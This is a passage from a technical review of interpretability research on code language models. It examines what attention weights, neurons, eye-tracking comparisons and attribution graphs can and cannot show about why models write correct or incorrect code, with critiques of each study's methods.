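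The paper reports that SyntaGuid fixed 28.3% of the wrong predictions in clone detection. This figure is the net drop in errors, from 22,017 to 15,786 in about 415,000 cases, which is a gain of 1.5 points in accuracy. Some predictions that were right before may have become wrong.

This experiment shows that the additional training loss improved the model, but not whether it did so by changing attention. The loss updates all of the model's parameters, including the feed-forward networks and the initial vectors. The model may have improved because its heads attend more to syntax, or because its hidden vectors encode token types more clearly and the attention weights changed as a result. Freezing everything except the query and key matrices during the guidance would help separate these explanations, since those matrices affect the output only through the attention weights. Even then, improving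 the model wouldn't make its attention map a faithful explanation of any single answer.

### Comparisons with programmers' gaze

Eye tracking records which parts of the code programmers look at and for how long. Gesi and Ahmed used an eye-tracking study of how experts and novices fix bugs to choose the types of token and statement for their work on attention. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, though, agreement with human gaze can support only the plausibility of an explanation, because a model may use tokens that nobody looks at.

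In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) compared developers with three models that generate text from left to right: CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J. They recorded 92 sessions in which 25 developers answered questions about code, then tested ten ways of processing CodeGen's attention weights against the recordings. The best predicted with 47% accuracy which line a developer would look at next, compared with 42.3% for a baseline that used other developers' recordings.

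The attention weights therefore contain information about how people explore code, which could help a tool suggest where to look next. But this is a correlation between the model's attention and people's behavior, and the study wasn't designed to test whether the model's answers depended on those lines. Choosing the best of ten methods may also have inflated the small lead over the baseline.

*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a different measure, SHAP, which estimates a token's importance from how the output changes when parts of the input are missing. It compared these estimates with where programmers looked while summarizing code and found no statistically significant relation. Closer agreement with programmers was not associated with better summaries either.

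SHAP comes closer to measuring cause than attention does because it changes the input. The result suggests that the tokens that influence a model's summary generally aren't the ones programmers spend time looking at, although noise in either measurement could also hide a relation. The result doesn't establish whether attention weights would have matched the gaze data, but it shows why a match wouldn't be enough, since weights that resembled a programmer's gaze could still differ from what influences the model.

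Researchers have since begun to use gaze data in training. *EyeMulator* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives tokens extra weight in the training loss according to how people looked at code in earlier eye-tracking experiments. It reports better results in code translation, completion and summarization, and the finished model needs no eye-tracking data. Like SyntaGuid, EyeMulator changes the training, so the gains are evidence that human gaze contains useful information about code. They do not show whether the trained model's attention explains its answers any more faithfully, but masking the highlighted tokens could test this.

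## Do the findings carry over to large code-writing models?

Most of the methods carry over to large code-writing models, but the numbers measured on CodeBERT don't. A model that writes code can use only the text before the current position, which changes what its attention weights can show. Some recent models also don't compute a weight for every earlier token. Researchers have found that raw attention weights in code-writing models help predict whether the generated code is correct, but no published study seems to have measured vector norms in a current code model.

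### How generating models differ

CodeBERT fills gaps in a finished piece of code, while a generating model writes one token after another. The generating model learns to predict the next token during training, with causal masking to hide the later ones. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the mask sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

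In a model that writes code from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In `if x: return y`, the colon can attend to "if", but "if" can't attend to the colon. Sibling tokens can therefore be linked in only one direction, so agreement scores from these models aren't directly comparable with CodeBERT's. The restriction also favours early tokens. If each of four tokens spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first would receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 in total and the last only 0.25. In CodeBERT, where every token can attend to all four, each would receive 1. A ranking of token types by attention received has to correct for this, because words such as "def" and "public" come early in a function.

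The training objective also matters, because in a generating model the vector at "return" has to help predict what comes after it. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) found that in code-generating models, line breaks receive more attention than any other tokens except attention sinks, and suggested that the models compress each line of code into the vector at its line break. If so, a large weight on a line break means the model is drawing on the whole line, but a count by token type would record it as attention to blank space.

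Two newer designs, sparse attention and compression, change the attention weights. *HySparse2* (2026) describes sparse attention as letting each token draw on only a subset of the stored entries, and compression as merging several tokens into fewer entries. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 models combine the two by selecting the highest-scoring compressed entries. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sparse designs from MiniMax, Qwen and LongCat. Some models are still released with full attention, including MiniMax-M2, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026).

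If full attention would give four tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, but the model selects only the first two, softmax raises their weights to 0.625 and 0.375 simply because the other two are left out. In many of these designs, a separate component called the indexer selects the tokens, so a link may be missing because the indexer excluded a token, not because the attention head gave it little weight.

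Compression is harder to deal with because if one entry combines `total`, `=`, `price` and `+`, nobody can divide its weight among the four tokens. CodeBERT has the same problem on a small scale with `):`. Selection alone should matter little for short code. The indexers in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* keep 2,048 positions, so a function of 200 tokens would lose none.

### Access to the weights

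Outsiders can't read the attention weights of closed models, because the companies that run them return only text and at most some token probabilities. They can examine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The studies below mostly use open models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 34 billion parameters. The largest of these is about 270 times the size of CodeBERT, but they are all well behind the coding systems of late 2026. Size may also change what a model learns, since Anand and colleagues suspect that larger code models rely more on memorised code.

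Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *TokenScope*, present a tool that records what an open model does at each step of writing code. Suppose the model gives `return` a probability of 0.6, `print` 0.3 and `yield` 0.1, and then writes `return`. TokenScope would report these values:

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | the model's probability for the token it wrote | 0.60 |
| Rank | the token's place among the candidates | 1 |
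| Surprisal | minus the logarithm of the probability | 0.51 |
| Margin | the top candidate's lead over the second | 0.30 |
| Entropy | uncertainty over all candidates | 0.90 |

Users can replace `return` with `print` and let the model continue, to see how much the rest of the program depends on that choice. For Python, the tool can also average the values over expressions, statements, lines or blocks.

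TokenScope summarises attention as "attention mass", the average attention a token receives from the tokens after it. The published formula divides by the sequence length minus one, whatever the token's position. In a sequence of 101 tokens, the first token would score 0.02 if every later token gave it a weight of 0.02. The 91st token would score only 0.002 if every later token gave it that same weight, because only ten tokens follow it. Esmaeili and Fard interpret attention mass as a token's continuing influence on later decisions, but attention weights alone can't establish influence.

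The paper demonstrates the tool on small Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters, which complete a sorting function from its first line. It reports no benchmark or user study, so it is unknown whether these displays help programmers find mistakes.

### Attention tables as images

A large model has too many heads for anyone to inspect by eye, so Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained an image model to inspect them. Their masked autoencoder, AP-MAE, treats each attention table as a greyscale picture, hides half of it and learns to reconstruct the missing squares.

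The attention tables came from StarCoder2, a family of open code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and 720, 1,152 and 1,920 attention heads, respectively. The team hid spans of 3 to 10 tokens in Java files outside StarCoder2's training data and kept tables from cases where the model filled the gap correctly. AP-MAE trained on 72 million tables, each covering 256 tokens. It also worked on StarCoder2 models it had not trained on, although its reconstruction loss rose from 0.0071–0.0076 to as much as 0.0101.

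The team first took the logarithm of every weight, because a few tokens receive most of the attention in any head and the reconstructions failed without this step. But on a logarithmic scale, the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 is as large as that between 0.1 and 1, so AP-MAE picks up faint patterns that may contribute almost nothing to a head's output.

The team then tested whether the patterns could predict the model's mistakes. They gave StarCoder2 ten kinds of gap to fill, such as identifiers, numbers and closing brackets, with 10,000 examples of each, half of which it filled correctly. They used AP-MAE's output to cluster each head's tables, and a classifier predicted from the clusters whether the answer was right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached just over 70% for line endings in the largest model, but only 55 to 60% for identifiers and string literals. The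 paper doesn't compare these results with predictions based on the probability StarCoder2 gave its own answer, which would take much less computation.

Finally, they set the outputs of some heads to zero, choosing them by their influence on the classifier. For each setting, they used 1,000 answers that had been right and 1,000 that had been wrong. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model, or 13.6% of the 2,000 cases, which matches the improvement the abstract reports.

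The gain may not carry over to normal use, where the model is wrong less than half the time. Suppose the intervention fixed 350 of the wrong answers (35%) and spoiled 79 of the right ones (7.9%), for a net gain of 271. If the model were normally right 90% of the time, the same rates would fix 3.5% of all answers and spoil 7.1%. Readers can't check this because the paper reports only net figures. The gain of 271 is also the best result from many settings, so it is probably inflated.

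Removing more heads destroyed the model's performance. On string literals, the 3-billion-parameter model got every previously correct answer wrong once the team had removed 100 or 200 of its 720 heads, depending on which end of the ranking they started from. Removing random heads caused a gradual decline instead, so the classifier does identify heads that matter.

It is less clear what the classifier shows about them. Accuracy rose at first whether the team removed heads associated with wrong answers or heads associated with right ones. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they haven't tested this.

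Setting a head to zero removes everything it adds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the vectors the head transfers. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a more specific intervention, which shifts the attention of selected heads towards tokens that control-flow or dependency analysis marks as relevant. The intervention is meant to help models with obfuscated code, but it could also test whether an attention pattern affects a prediction.

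### Links between the task and the code

In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also predict mistakes from raw attention weights, but they measure how closely the generated code is linked to the task description. They turn each weight α into a distance of 1 − α, then find the smallest total distance that connects every generated token to the description, either directly or through other generated tokens. For example, a token with a weight of 0.6 on the description connects at a distance of 0.4. A second token with a weight of 0.1 on the description but 0.5 on the first token connects through the first, at a distance of 0.5. The total is 0.9, and a higher total means weaker links. A classifier combines such measures from all heads.

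The team tested ten code models with up to 34 billion parameters. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 50. On programs that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote for HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, CodeTD scored 86.4 and the best earlier attention-based method scored 81.7. Using the length of the generated code as the predictor gave 58.5. Using CodeTD to choose among several attempts raised the share of correct answers from 39.1% to 56.7%.

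Classifiers trained on one set of exercises did worse on another, with scores from 56.9 to 80.3. The lowest score was below the 69.8 obtained using the model's average token probability, a measure that requires no training.

Voronkova and colleagues suspect that models often make mistakes because their attention drifts away from the task. One of their own results makes this doubtful. They let one model write the code and took the attention weights from another model reading it, and for most of the writers, the weights from a model called Magicoder worked best. The signal must then lie at least partly in the text of the task and the code, and not in how the writing model arrived at it. (The paper also contradicts itself on whether a high or a low score indicates a mistake, but the classifier learns the direction from its training data.)

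### Neurons and layers

Other researchers have looked beyond attention. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for neurons that specialise in C++, Java, Python, Go or JavaScript. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes, called its activation. Its score for a language $L$ is

$$\text{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\big[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot |\nabla_{a_n(s)} \mathcal{L}(s)|\,\big],$$

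the size of the activation $a_n$ times the size of the loss gradient, averaged over code samples $s$ in that language. A neuron with a high score counts as specialised if its best language scores at least 1.5 times as high as the second best.

To check the selection, the team set these neurons to zero and gave the models programming tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of tasks Llama solved.

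| Neurons set to zero | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 34.8 |
| 4,656 Python neurons | 7.9 | 26.8 |
| 4,656 random neurons | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| 315 Go neurons | 44.5 | 4.3 |
| 315 random neurons | 48.2 | 32.9 |

The Go neurons are very specific to their language, but the Python neurons are less so. Removing the Python neurons also cut Llama's JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%. In Qwen, removing them lowered the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9%, but removing random neurons also lowered it, to 54.9%.

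An older method, LAPE, selects neurons by how their activations are distributed across languages, without using gradients. Removing the Python neurons it selected lowered Llama's Python score only to 42.8%. A large activation, like a large attention weight, does not necessarily have a large effect.

Yin and colleagues also compared whole layers. In layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen, a function's average vector changed little when they renamed its variables or replaced it with a version in another language. A linear classifier was also worst at identifying each token's grammatical category in these layers. They called these "concept layers" and used vectors from them to find code clones without fine-tuning. The F1 score reached 0.823 for Llama and about 0.86 for Qwen, compared with 0.684 and 0.768 when they asked the models directly.

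The apparent reversal from CodeBERT, where probes recovered the syntax tree best from layer 5 of 12, may arise because the probes measure different things. Early layers can often reveal a token's category from the word itself, whereas rebuilding a tree requires relations between tokens. Running AST-Probe on Llama would show whether the two models differ.

### Attribution graphs

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judge generated code line by line from the calculations that produced it. They use attribution graphs, a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. This method replaces each feed-forward network with a transcoder, which imitates the network but divides its work among many features, only a few of which are active at once. The links in the graph show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token.

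The team had Gemma-2-2B-it, a small general model, solve the Python exercises in MBPP and their translations into Java and C++. GPT-4o labelled about 8,000 lines of the resulting code as right or wrong. A classifier predicted these labels from properties of each line's graph, such as its number of active features and the density of its links. The table shows the classifier's AUROC.

| Method | Python | Java | C++ |
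|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight baselines, such as the model's confidence | 51.4 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| CodeCircuit, trained on the same language | 79.9 | 68.1 | 72.2 |
| CodeCircuit, trained on another language | 53.2 to 55.4 | 58.7 to 62.2 | 57.1 to 59.3 |

The classifier clearly beats the baselines within a language but barely beats them across languages, so the paper's claim of "universal" signs of error is too strong. The classifier is also far from practical use, because to catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, it would have to flag 78% of the correct ones.

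The labels may make the task easier. GPT-4o was told that once a line violates the task, every later line is wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled "wrong", and a classifier could exploit this if it can infer from the graphs how much code came before. The paper doesn't report how well a classifier would do with the line number alone. For Python, the score rises from about 80 to 92 as the programs get longer, which fits this explanation.

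He and colleagues also describe an intervention on a binary search in which Gemma wrote `high = mid`, which can cause an endless loop. When they suppressed one feature, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. This is good evidence that the feature mattered in that program, but they report no success rate over a larger set of programs.

### What fixed attention leaves unexplained

Attribution graphs of this kind treat the attention weights from the original run as constants and trace what passes through them. This keeps the calculation linear, so each contribution has a definite size, but the graphs don't show why a head attended to one token and not another.

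In code, the main question is often why a head attended to one variable rather than another. When a model writes `high` in the last line of a binary search, it has to choose between `high`, `low` and `mid`, which all occur earlier. A graph with fixed attention can show that information from an earlier `high` supported the choice. If the model had written `low` because a head attended to the wrong variable, the graph would show information arriving from `low`, but not why the head attended to it.

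Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts. The original graphs also add up the contributions of all heads, so they don't show which head carried the information. The team works at Anthropic, so it could examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model.

Their remedy starts from the attention score before softmax, which is a dot product of a query and a key. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, $u_a$ at the attending token and $v_b$ at the attended one, the score splits into one term for each pair, apart from constants and an error term:

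$$\Big(\sum_a u_a\Big)^{T} W \Big(\sum_b v_b\Big) = \sum_{a,b} u_a^{T}\, W\, v_b.$$

Here $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention to that token.

In one example, Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The method showed that the relevant heads respond to a feature that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. The team then removed this feature from the keys alone, in 3 to 10% of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is much more direct evidence that attention affected a prediction than a correlation or the removal of a whole head, because the intervention left those heads' value vectors unchanged.

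The method explains a token's attention score, but the token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and the team still has to look for important competing tokens by hand. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also tries to explain why each head attends where it does. Applying either method to the choice between `high` and `low` would fill the gap in CodeCircuit's graphs.

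### Vector norms in newer models

The mathematics needed for a norm-based study of current models already exists. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives the required decomposition for the Llama and Qwen model families, which normalise their vectors differently from BERT. Several open code models, including CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, belong to these families.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses norms, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, but applies them to stories. It measures the norm of a head's summed weighted value vectors, which shows how large the head's total output is but not which tokens it came from.

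Line breaks would be a good first test on code. If they hold summaries of whole lines, as *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* suggests, their transformed vectors should be long enough that their high attention weights produce large contributions. If the vectors are short, line breaks are probably like CodeBERT's special tokens.
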